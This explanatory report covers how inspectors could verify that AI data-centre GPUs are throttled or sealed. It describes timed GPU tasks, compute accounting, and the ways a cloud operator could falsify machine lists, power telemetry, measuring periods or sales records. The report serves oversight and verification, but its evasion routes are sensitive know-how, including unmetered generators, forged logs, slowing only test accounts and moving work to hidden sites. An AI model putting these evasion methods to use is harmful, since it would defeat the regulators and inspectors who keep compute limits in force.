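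### Timed tasks

Monfared and colleagues designed four timed tasks for an inspector who trusts neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it. Each task includes fresh random numbers, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance. The inspector checks that the answer is correct and records how long it took. The researchers tested the tasks on a T4, an older and smaller NVIDIA GPU, and on an H100, with and without language models running on the same chip.

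| Task | What the GPU has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Try inputs until a scrambling function gives a low enough number | T4: times varied widely, and rose when a language model shared the GPU |
| Repeated squaring | Square large numbers many times, each step using the result of the last | T4: times varied much less and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large random matrices until a result meets a target | H100: larger language models on the same GPU caused longer delays |
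| Memory test | Process 60 GB of random data stored in the GPU's own memory | H100: more than 350 milliseconds slower if the data was in the computer's main memory instead |

The first three tasks use different parts of the chip, so different competing work affects each one. Squaring, for example, uses the general-purpose arithmetic circuits, while the matrix puzzle uses the circuits that do most of a language model's computation. Running any of the three continuously raised the GPU's power draw and slowed the language model. The memory test, which ran at random moments within two-minute periods, had almost no effect on power draw or the model's speed.

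To decide whether a GPU passes, the inspector averages the time per round, T, and compares it with the minimum rate required, λ_min. The GPU passes if

T ≤ 1 ÷ λ_min

This rule tests for a minimum speed, so a GPU that obeys the limit by running in a reduced mode could fail it. Reversing the rule so that slow answers pass would not solve the problem, because a full-speed GPU could pass by waiting before it answers. The tasks can still catch an operator that forgets to wait, since an answer that comes too quickly proves a breach.

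Monfared and colleagues did not set formal thresholds or measure the tests' false alarm rate, and they describe the results as indications of use, not proof. Kimpson and colleagues object that the tasks run on the operator's untrusted hardware.

The memory test comes closest to proving an upper limit, because it shows that something is filling the memory, but it limits only the size of the models a GPU can run quickly. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 60 GB of random data leaves 20 GB for everything else. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion weights, it did not fit in the remaining space, so part of the random data moved to the computer's main memory and the answers arrived noticeably later. A model with 8 billion two-byte weights takes up only 16 GB and could still run at close to full speed.

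An operator could also keep the random data on a second GPU of the same model. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences, but it identifies only the GPU's model. They accept this loophole because they mainly want to stop an operator from handing the task to a different type of machine. To enforce a compute limit, the inspector would also need to know where every GPU was.

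A built-in throttle is harder to verify if software can't detect it. Ma and Forzani's memory restrictions have no software interface, which makes them harder to undo but also means the machine's software can't report whether one is on. Slow answers may be the only outward sign. A manufacturer could add a signed status signal that software can read but not change, but the inspector would then have to trust the manufacturer again.

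### Filling the spare capacity

Proof of a minimum amount of work is more useful if the inspector also knows the chip's maximum. Suppose a chip can do C operations in an hour. If its declared work uses D of them and tasks set by the inspector use another I, hidden work can't exceed C − D − I, provided all the operations use the same number format. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar approach for whole data centres, called compute accounting, in which the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

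Under Kimpson and colleagues' formula, an A100 doing declared 16-bit work at half its peak rate has room for one machine's worth of hidden 8-bit operations. If the inspector's tasks took up another 45% of the chip's time, the remaining 5% would be enough for about 0.10 machines' worth. This bound doesn't depend on the chip's power draw or the energy each operation uses.

In practice the inspector couldn't fill a chip so completely. The A100 in those tests reached only 79% of its published 16-bit rate, even on matrix multiplication. An inspector who relied on the published figure would have to assume 21% of the chip was still free, enough for 0.42 machines of hidden 8-bit work. Measuring each chip's actual maximum rate before the reduced mode begins would narrow the gap, as long as the operator couldn't make the chip look slower during that test.

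The tasks also have to take much more computation to do than to check. Matrix multiplication is a good choice because the inspector can check it with a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 and that Monfared and colleagues used. To check that A × B = C, the inspector picks a random column of zeros and ones, v, and compares A × (B × v) with C × v. If C is wrong, the chance of missing the error is at most 1 in 2 with one comparison and at most 1 in 32 with five, each with a new random v. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, five comparisons take about 1/2,200 of the arithmetic that the multiplication takes.

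But a correct answer doesn't prove that the GPU did the expected number of operations. Strassen's method, known since 1969, saves up to an eighth of the multiplications each time the operator applies it, and the operator could use the time saved for hidden work. The operator could also send the task to an undeclared GPU. Sending it would take little time, because the random matrices can be generated from a short string of numbers.

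Filling the spare capacity uses a lot of electricity. In the earlier example, the reduced mode lowers the power of 1,000 accelerators from 700 to 420 kilowatts. Keeping them fully busy could use up the whole 280-kilowatt saving, about 2,450 megawatt-hours a year. This rules the method out for an operator that has promised a utility to use less power. A regulator that cares only about the AI system's computing rate might accept the extra power use, especially for a few days. The inspector could replace the random matrices with useful work, such as scientific simulations, but the results would usually be harder to check.

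### Sealing machines instead of slowing them

Disconnecting half the machines instead of slowing all of them would avoid most of these difficulties. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback when monitoring can't give enough assurance. Following the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, they would have the operator power off the hardware and the inspector continuously verify that it stays off. When the chips are all at one monitored site, someone can cut their power from a single point.

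The inspector can check a disconnected machine with simple tools. Its supply cable should carry no current, and even an idle A100 draws about 60 watts, so a meter on a small circuit would show if someone had reconnected it. Petrie and Aarne note that the tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear material would be fairly simple to adapt, and that data centres usually have cameras already. People have found ways to defeat some older seals, but it would be difficult to do this undetected on a large share of the machines.

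Sealing half the machines halves the site's maximum rate in every number format, and for both prefill and decode. Hidden work on the running machines can't push the site past that maximum. Halving every clock gives no such guarantee for decode. The table compares the two methods for a site with 1,000 H100s in 250 servers:

| | Slow all 1,000 to half speed | Seal 500 and run 500 normally |
|---|---|---|
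| What the inspector has to confirm | The speed of 1,000 running chips | That 125 listed servers have no power |
| Time for one answer | Longer, especially in prefill | Unchanged |
| Memory available for models | All of it | Half |
| Power, including the servers | About 446 kW | About 448 kW |
| Time to impose | Under a second | Long enough to shut down and seal the servers |
| Return to full speed | One command | Someone has to break the seals and restart the servers |

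Slowing 1,000 chips to half their usual output takes almost the same power as running 500 at full speed and switching off the rest, although a slower chip uses less energy per answer. In the Erlangen tests, an H100 produced about half its usual output at 250 watts, so 1,000 of them would draw 250 kilowatts, while 500 at their full 700 watts would draw 350. But slowing all the chips keeps every server switched on. If the fans, power supplies and other unmetered parts of each server draw 783 watts, as in Kocher and colleagues' machine, they add 196 kilowatts for 250 servers and 98 for 125, bringing the totals to 446 and 448 kilowatts. Both methods also leave the equivalent of 500 H100s unused, which cost about $16 million at the 2025 price.

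The main weakness of sealing is that it doesn't slow an AI system that still fits on the remaining machines. An agent attacking a network would work as fast as before, though the operator could run only half as many such agents. Sealing therefore suits limits on total computation or the number of copies, while a throttle is better when people need time to react to what one system is doing.

Lowering clocks is also easier to reverse than sealing servers. An operator can raise a clock again within a second, which helps after a false alarm but gives the inspector little chance to notice a breach. Restarting sealed servers takes longer and leaves broken seals behind. In an emergency, the operator could use both methods, immediately lowering every clock and then sealing half the machines over the next few hours. If investigators decided that the remaining systems were safe to run at full speed,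 the operator could then restore their clocks. The inspector would have relied on the operator's word about the clock rate for only those few hours.

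## Where a cloud operator could falsify the record

An inspector relies on a chain of records to learn how fast a data centre's chips run. The operator lists its machines and the cables that supply their power. Sensors on each accelerator measure its power, firmware converts the measurements into numbers, and software on the server stores them. The operator then picks a period, adds up the numbers and sends a report. It usually controls every part of this chain except the utility's meter. It could mislead the inspector without changing any numbers, by reporting true readings from the wrong machines or the wrong hours.

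Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computation into accounting for what known data centres do and making sure there are no hidden ones. The second task is much harder because inspectors cannot meter a site they don't know about.

### The list of machines

A power envelope applies only to the machines on the operator's list. The operator could leave some out, describe running servers as spares, or enter an older chip model in place of a newer one that does more work per watt. If the missing machines drew power from a separate, unmetered source, the inspector would still find that the list matched the meter.

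Manufacturers' delivery records can independently show that an operator owns more chips than it lists, but often not where the others are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of the chips, though that search covered only large sites. To find out what is at the declared site, someone has to walk through it and compare serial numbers, or obtain signed proof of identity from the chips.

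Even an honest list of servers needs explaining when some of them are out of use. *Green 500* (Richart, Paolini and colleagues, 2026) describes power measurements on Kuma, a cluster at the Swiss university EPFL with 84 servers of four H100s each. Four of these servers were unavailable for the tests, and the researchers had switched off another 20 that held a different GPU. An inspector who found 24 inactive servers in a commercial data centre would need to confirm that they stayed inactive.

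### The electrical boundary

An undeclared second supply cable would have the same effect as a battery or generator behind the meter. The inspector's reading would be correct for the power passing through the meter but lower than the machines' total power use.

Two honest measurements of the same cluster can also disagree because they cover different equipment. In 2024 the Kuma team used the meters in the racks' own power strips and recorded an average of 274.4 kilowatts with the GPUs capped at 700 watts. In 2025 they fitted separate meters to the supply rails above the racks and recorded 291.9 kilowatts, 6% more. The rails also fed cooling fans and the network for the 20 servers that were off. Richart and colleagues attribute the rest of the difference to noise and coarse sampling in the older readings, but by 2025 the cluster also had new software and repaired GPUs, and it ran the benchmark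 3% faster.

The difference of 17.5 kilowatts equals the full power draw of 25 H100s. An inspector who compared a rack reading from one month with a rail reading from the next could miss that many accelerators, or accuse an honest operator of hiding them.

Heat is a useful check because it does not depend on where the electricity came from. Nearly all the power a server draws turns into heat, and if water carries it away, the amount follows from two simple measurements:

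heat in kilowatts ≈ 4.19 × flow in litres per second × temperature rise in °C

If the cooling water warms by 10 °C, removing 420 kilowatts of heat takes about 10 litres a second, and removing 700 takes about 17. A hidden battery or generator would lower the electricity reading but not the flow of water. Measuring the flow is less precise than measuring electricity, and other equipment may share the cooling system, but detecting a discrepancy of 280 kilowatts doesn't require much precision. In winter, EPFL feeds Kuma's heat into the campus heating system. If a commercial site sold its heat to a similar system, the buyer would have its own record.

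On-site generation was central to a US case of false claims about saving power. In 2013 Rumford Paper Company, which ran a mill in Maine, agreed to a $10 million penalty in a settlement with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale electricity markets. According to the commission's investigators, the mill ran its own generator less than usual while the grid operator was working out its baseline, so it bought more electricity from the grid. It later resumed normal operation and collected payments for a reduction. The utility's meter was accurate throughout, and the readings changed because of how the mill ran its generator. A fixed ceiling on power prevents this method, but an operator could still evade the ceiling with an unmetered generator.

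### From the sensor to the log

An error near the start of the telemetry path affects everything after it, including the power cap, because the chip's controller uses the same reading. If a card under-reports its power by 10%, a cap of 420 watts lets it draw 467. The log would show 420, and the codes that explain the clock rate would look normal.

Some of AMD's desktop processors ran on false power readings in this way. PC Gamer's *AMD downplays Ryzen lifespan concerns over motherboard power misreporting* explains that the Ryzen processors of the time relied on a motherboard controller for their power readings, and that the motherboard's manufacturer had to set the correct scale in its firmware. If the scale was too small, the processor underestimated its power and could exceed AMD's limit without registering it.

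TechPowerUp's *HWInfo's Power Reporting Deviation Sensor Reveals How Motherboard Makers are Cheating Ryzen* (2020) describes how the problem became public in June 2020, when the monitoring program HWiNFO added a test for it. Tom's Hardware's *Tested* then compared the reported power with readings from a physical meter on three motherboards. On one board, which ran firmware its maker had supplied to reviewers, the processor reported about 60 watts while the meter averaged about 165. Losses on the motherboard could explain perhaps 25 watts of that gap. Despite the extra power, the processor ran only 2% faster on this board than on a rival's with the same cooler, at about 4.125 GHz compared with 4.05 GHz.

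Newer firmware largely fixed the fault. AMD said it was looking into the reports and did not expect a material effect on the processors' lifespan. It remained unclear whether anyone had meant to cheat, and Tom's Hardware thought a company that wanted to fool reviewers would have picked a less obvious figure. The other two boards had over-reported power with some versions of their firmware, which can slow the processor slightly. HWiNFO's test also exaggerated, giving a 12% deviation for a board whose readings the reviewers considered about right, so an inspector relying on such a tool alone could have accused the wrong company.

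An operator would find it harder to change the scale on a data-centre GPU, because the sensor sits on the card and the manufacturer signs the firmware. The numbers are easier to change after they leave the card, since the server's administrator can forge them and the log is an ordinary file. Cloud servers also run virtualisation software, which divides a machine among customers. Monfared and colleagues note that this software hides low-level readings, making it difficult to tell how much of the chip each customer used.

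The inspector can expose a false reading at any of these stages by putting an outside meter on a few servers and comparing its readings with the reported ones. The inspector has to choose the servers, but doesn't need many. If 25 of a site's 250 servers give false readings and the inspector meters 20 at random, the chance of missing all 25 is about 11%. If the inspector meters 40, it is about 1%.

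### The measuring period

An operator can also report correct readings from an unrepresentative period. The Green500's rules used to make this possible. At the lowest level of measurement, a site had to measure power for only a fifth of the benchmark's main phase and could choose which fifth, as long as it avoided the first and last tenths. On a machine with GPUs, power falls towards the end of the run because less work remains, so a late measurement could understate the average.

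*Node Variability in Large-Scale Power Measurements* (Scogland, Azose et al., 2015) reports that choosing a favourable interval lowered the TSUBAME-KFC cluster's measured power by 10.9% in November 2013. A year later, the same method could have improved the efficiency figure of the German cluster L-CSC by 23.9%. L-CSC averaged 59.1 kilowatts over the main phase, but 63.9 in the first fifth and 46.8 in the last. *The L-CSC cluster* (2017) calls the lowest-level rules "exploitable" and explains that the team, which still took first place, measured the whole run instead.

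Nobody had broken a rule, and the weakness became known because specialists presented the discrepancies at supercomputing conferences in 2013 and 2014. Scogland and colleagues recommended measuring power for exactly the period that counts towards the speed result, and the Green500 began to change its requirements. The researchers also warned that DVFS makes a partial measurement less reliable, because a site can run at its lowest voltage while power is being measured and run faster the rest of the time.

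An operator who knows in advance when the inspector will take readings can run the chips in reduced mode only at those times, and the readings will still be genuine. A running total of energy use would reveal the higher consumption between readings at almost no extra cost.

An inspector also needs to check the timestamps on the readings. Kuma's four rail meters could not set their clocks over the network, and two were about two seconds behind. The researchers corrected this by lining up small variations in the mains frequency, which were the same on every rail. An inspector could use these variations to date a file of readings if someone had independently recorded the frequency elsewhere on the same grid. A file from a different day would not match that record.

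### Work moved to another site

An operator can slow one site and send the work to another. The inspector would see a genuine fall in power at the declared site, as happened at Ashburn when some of its requests went to Chicago, but the operator's claim that the AI system had slowed down would be false.

Monitoring network traffic would not help much. A site with 1,000 H100s running the small language model from the Erlangen tests produces about 2.2 million tokens a second at full speed. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 9 megabytes a second, which many office connections could carry. Training involves much more traffic between chips, but *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to split a large training run among several data centres with little loss of efficiency,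 and therefore concludes that small data centres would need checking as well as large ones.

Independent evidence here comes mainly from other companies and from people. A cloud provider that rents chips to the operator has a contract and billing records, and employees may know where the requests went. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly simple to set up because they need no new technology, though their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. An operator could alter a log with the help of one or two trusted engineers, but it would need many more to move a commercial service to a secret site.

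### What a cloud customer can see

How well customers can check the operator's record depends on what they buy. Those who pay for a model's answers see the text, the number of tokens billed and the time each answer took, but nothing about the chip. Those who rent a virtual machine with its own GPU can usually read its clock rate and power, although the readings pass through software and firmware that the customer does not control. If several customers share the GPU, its power reading covers all of them. A customer who rents a whole server may have root access and could then lift the throttle, so an operator that declares a reduced mode would have to withhold that access.

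Users can't reliably tell how fast a chip is running from how fast they receive answers. A GPU that produces 2,000 tokens a second for 40 users gives each of them 50 tokens a second. If it produces half as many tokens for 20 users, each still gets 50 and wouldn't notice a change.

A slowdown can also have innocent causes. On the Kuma cluster, lowering the GPUs' power cap from 700 to 450 watts reduced average power by 29% and benchmark speed by 11%. Before repairs, some of the same servers had slowed down after two or three consecutive runs because faulty thermal pads let the GPUs overheat. A customer whose job ran 11% slower could not tell whether a power cap or a faulty thermal pad was the cause. Customers also have little reason to report chips that are running faster than the operator told the regulator.

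A customer, like an inspector with a timed task, can prove a breach but not compliance. Even a breach may go undetected, because the operator may treat known testers differently from everyone else, as phone makers have done.

### Phones that recognised a test

*They're (Almost) All Dirty*, a 2013 article by Lal Shimpi and Klug for the review site AnandTech, examined 13 phones and other mobile devices. Eight detected at least one speed-testing app by name and immediately switched the processor to its highest clock rate, whereas the clock rose gradually for other apps. Lal Shimpi and Klug exposed this by running the same tests under names that the devices did not recognise. A Samsung Galaxy Note 3 scored 4.4% higher on a processor test under the familiar name, although different software settings accounted for part of that. On a graphics test the gain was 3–10%. Futuremark, the maker of the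 3DMark test, removed several Samsung and HTC devices from its rankings.

Users discovered a larger difference in 2022. Samsung's Game Optimizing Service was slowing thousands of apps on Galaxy phones. Its list of apps left out the popular speed tests, Android Authority reported. When a Korean YouTuber renamed 3DMark so that the phone identified it as the game Genshin Impact, its score dropped drastically. Samsung released an update that March, and the makers of Geekbench banned the last four generations of Galaxy flagships from their rankings, according to TechSpot's *Geekbench bans four generations of Galaxy devices over benchmark manipulation*.

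The legal consequences took much longer. *FTC's Samsung penalty revives questions over regulatory consistency* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korea's Fair Trade Commission imposed a tentative fine of about 20 billion won ($15 million) on 27 October 2026 for advertising the devices' gaming performance without disclosing the restrictions. Samsung denies that the advertising was deceptive. A lower court had dismissed customers' claims for damages. In a mediation decision that became final in March 2026, the Seoul High Court found it difficult to call the advertising deceptive because performance depends on heat, battery life and frame rate as well as the processor's clock speed.

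An official told Lee that the commission had needed the four years to verify the technical issues. Verifying a limit on AI computation would have to be faster, since efficiency gains might offset a halved computing rate within months.

An inspector can adapt the renaming trick by buying the service through ordinary accounts and sending requests that look like other customers' work. If the operator slowed only the known test accounts, the inspector would see faster service on the ordinary ones.

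### Checking two stories against each other

The motherboard reported less power than the processor drew, and Samsung advertised fast phones that its software slowed down. An AI operator could have reasons to make both kinds of false statement about the same machines, telling a regulator that they run slowly and customers that they run fast. If a grid operator pays for power cuts, the AI operator also has a reason to overstate its normal draw. Its statements become harder to keep consistent with each additional audience.

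Take the site with 1,000 H100s again. The operator tells the regulator that it has capped them at about 250 watts, which halves their output on the small model, and tells its customers that the service runs at full speed. One busy hour would produce very different records in the two cases:

| Record for one hour at full load | Chips at half output | Chips at full output | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|---|
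| Tokens generated | 3.9 billion | 7.9 billion | Customers, each for their own share |
| Electricity for the servers | 446 kWh | 896 kWh | The inspector, with a meter on the feeder |
| Electricity for the whole site | 580 kWh | 1,165 kWh | The utility |
| Cooling water, with a 10 °C rise | 10.6 litres per second | 21.4 litres per second | Any company that runs the cooling or buys the heat |
| Response times | Longer, or fewer users served | As before | Customers |

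The figures for the whole site assume that cooling and other overheads add 30% to the servers' power, as Richart and colleagues estimate for EPFL's data centre.

If the operator billed customers for 6 billion tokens in that hour, either some of the chips ran above half output or other machines did some of the work. The utility's record and the water flow would help show which. Readings near 1,165 kilowatt-hours and 21 litres a second would mean that the declared chips had broken the limit. Readings near 580 kilowatt-hours and 11 litres a second would point to another site. If the utility recorded low electricity use but the water flow was high, the inspector should look for a battery or a generator.

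Records from a quiet hour are much weaker evidence than records from a busy one. If customers bought only 3 billion tokens in that hour, chips at either speed could have supplied them, and response times might not differ much. The inspector should therefore ask for records from the busiest hours before and after the reduced mode began. If peak sales and response times did not change at all, either the site had a lot of spare capacity or the throttle was not working.

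Sales records give only a minimum for the work a site has done, because they leave out free users and the company's own research. Both add to the site's electricity use and heat output. If a site uses full power but sells only half of what it could produce, it may be idling inefficiently or training a new model, and the operator should have to explain which.

Tokens also differ in how much computation they need. A larger model needs more for each one, and a prompt that the system has already stored needs almost none. The inspector would have to measure the possible output again whenever the operator changed its model or software. Matching totals would not rule out hidden arithmetic, because the tokens in this example use only about 4% of an H100's peak 16-bit rate even at full output, and the meter can't show whether low-energy operations used the rest.

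Each of these records can be wrong, but an operator would have to falsify them all consistently. Although it could alter its own logs in an afternoon, it would need the help of many people outside the company to change the utility's bills, thousands of customers' invoices and the flow of water through a pipe.

### An inspector's checklist

The checks that could expose the most for the least money come first. The amounts refer to the declaration for 1,000 accelerators with a 420-kilowatt ceiling.

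| Order | What to check | What a false statement could hide | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electrical boundary: trace every cable, battery and generator, and compare the power with the heat | All 1,000 accelerators at full speed, on 280 kW from an unmetered source | Low: a visit by an electrician, then seals and a flow meter |
| 2 | List of machines: count them and match serial numbers with delivery records | Any number of unlisted accelerators on another supply | Low: a few days on site, if manufacturers share their records |
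| 3 | Measuring period: read a continuous energy total at times the inspector chooses | Full speed whenever nobody is measuring | Very low, once a trusted meter is in place |
| 4 | Sales and response times: compare the busiest hours with what the slowed chips could produce | Up to the whole difference between reduced and full output | Moderate: access to confidential accounts, and test purchases |
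| 5 | Telemetry: put outside meters on about 40 randomly chosen servers | With a 10% error on every card, 47 kW, or 67 accelerators at full power | Moderate: meters and some interruption to the service |
| 6 | Other sites: examine rental contracts and chip purchases, and interview staff | As much computation as the operator owns or can rent elsewhere | High, and never complete |

Telemetry ranks low because a trusted meter on the feeder limits the damage from false sensor readings. If the GPUs' own readings were the only evidence, it would rank first. Other sites rank last only because of the cost, even though an operator could hide more there than through everything else in the table. The inspector can open a confidential channel for whistleblowers on the first day, before any meters arrive.
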